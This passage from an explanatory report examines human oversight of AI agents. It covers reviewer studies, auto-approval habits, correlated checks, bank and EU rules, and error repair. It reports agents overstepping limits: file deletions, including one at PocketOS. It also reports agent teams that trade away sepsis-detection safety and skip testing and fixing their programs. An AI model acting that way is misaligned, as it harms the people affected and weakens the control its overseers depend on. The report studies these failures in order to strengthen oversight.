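De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff succeeded because they heard the calls themselves, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these mattered most. If experience without the tool was essential, the safeguard will weaken as new staff replace the old. The lender's loan officer, with 30 seconds for each file and no time to open the pay slip, has none of these advantages.

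### People checking an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check code written by an agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

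Participants missed the defect in 43 of the 71 tasks that contained one (61%). In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

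When the automatic checks failed visibly, participants readily found the problem. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more careful. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

The participants were mostly intermediate programmers with little to lose from a mistake, so professionals might do better on their own systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight experiments use similarly artificial checking tasks.

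Field evidence points to a different problem, which is that people stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files and found that the user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

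This is understandable, because nearly all the requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a developer answers 200 a day, the developer will see a harmful one about once every 50 working days. Fewer and clearer requests would help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review actions that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have serious effects. It also recommends planting known errors among the items for review. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the company knows that their approval doesn't prove an item is correct.

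The timing of a review also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the work, because checking only the output does not reliably reveal the agents' errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval after an irreversible action, the person learns about the action but has no control over it.

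### Two checks that miss the same error

Companies often add a second check when they do not trust the first. If each check misses a share *q* of errors and the misses are independent, both miss *q*² of them. If the misses have a correlation ρ, then

chance that both miss = *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

| Correlation between misses | Missed per 1,000 errors if each check misses 10% | Missed per 1,000 errors if each check misses 60% |
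|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 360 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 432 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 480 |
| 1 | 100 | 600 |

At a 10% miss rate, one check would miss 100 of 1,000 errors. A second check would reduce this to 10 if its misses were independent of the first's, but only to 55 if the two had a correlation of 0.5. The last column uses roughly the miss rate of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. At that rate, two independent reviewers would still miss more than a third of the errors.

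Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. At Citigroup, one missing price disabled two checks. A second loan officer who sees only the completed form will probably accept the same invented income as the first, but one who opens the pay slip could notice that it is illegible. Hiding the first officer's decision from the second would also help, since people may follow a colleague's approval as readily as a machine's.

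### Teams of agents that check one another

Software can review far more decisions than people can, so a company might assign agents to check other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

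The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The test data had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, so the lowest possible average cost is

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

The agents had to sacrifice part of one goal, and the teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. Each team had a manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs missed about 17 more sepsis patients out of 28 than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap,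 at 3 points. A company can't predict how careful a team will be from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less about a problem because it seems to be someone else's. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task.

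| Change to the sepsis team | Average gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| One coder made safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the safety specification before dividing up the work, and the specification seems to have made each coder more cautious about its own part. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

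The coders were not obviously wrong to stay within their own parts, since an agent that ignores the limits of its task can also do damage. As in the Flash Crash, the harm came from how the parts worked together. People contributed too, by setting goals that no program could meet.

The evidence that a lead with authority helps is fairly strong for the sepsis task, but the study tested only Claude models, and other companies' models may respond differently. A language model labelled the agents' behaviour. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

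### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The model risk guidance of April 2026 left out generative and agentic AI. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use such systems. The term "super intelligence" follows a recent executive order and refers to the technologies that American law had called artificial intelligence. These need not be more intelligent than people, and the framework also discusses simple agents that follow fixed rules.

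According to the OCC, these systems can "introduce, amplify or modify risk" in existing categories such as credit and operational risk. This resembles the distinction between origination and amplification, but concerns risks rather than errors. If the lender uses a language model to read pay slips, it introduces the risk of invented incomes even if the model never invents one.

Under the framework, stronger controls may be appropriate where a failure would have worse consequences. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by how much authority the bank has given it to act, and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Knight's router, a simple program with direct access to the market,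 fits this reasoning.

The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice can depend on whether the bank can reverse the action and how many decisions the system makes. Watching would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

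The framework creates no new obligations for banks, though it indicates what examiners may ask. Examiners were already asking about AI "kill switches" in routine examinations by the middle of the year, as Tolomia reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). Linking control to consequences is sensible, but if human oversight counts when classifying a system, the lender could cite its loan officers' 30-second approvals as a reason to treat its system as less risky. An examiner would need to ask how many errors those officers catch.

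### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but this duty does not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the rules on high-risk systems as applying from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

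The postponement did not change the duty, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

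Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that it is awkward to place this duty on the provider, which designs the system, when the organisation using the system employs the overseers and controls much of what causes the bias. That organisation must appoint competent people but has no specific duty about automation bias. The provider's duty will also be hard to enforce, because many decisions have no known right answer that a court could use to establish that an overseer relied too much on the machine.

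Awareness may not help much either. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the silent defects. They caught more when they spent longer on a task, but an overseer's employer decides how much time each case gets.

### Whether the origin matters once the damage starts

The same limits can contain an error wherever it came from, so asking about its origin may seem unnecessary. A cap on losses would have stopped both Citigroup's mistyped order and Knight's runaway router. A working backup restores a deleted database whether an agent or an engineer deleted it. The OCC's framework likewise links controls to consequences.

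This objection is largely right about containment. A company can't foresee every error, so limits that work regardless of the cause should come first. But the origin of an error still affects who can set the limit. Nobody at Knight wanted the router's trades, so the firm's own staff could have set a limit that stopped them. Robodebt's officials believed that an average was good enough evidence of a debt, so to them a large number of debts looked like success. When an organisation holds the mistaken view, the limit has to come from outside, for example from a court.

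The origin of an error matters more for repair. Suppose the lender discovers after 200 days that its program has been misreading "gross income". It can correct the rule and run all 4 million stored files through the program again, which will identify the 400,000 people it wrongly refused. If the program has been inventing incomes instead, there is no rule to correct. Staff would have to compare each stored income with its pay slip, which would take one reviewer about 9,500 working days at one minute per slip. If the system had recorded a source for every income, they could start with the incomes that had no source.

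A wrong diagnosis can also make the damage worse, as it did when Knight's staff removed the new code. Even if they had disconnected the router first, they could not have safely reconnected it until they found the old program.
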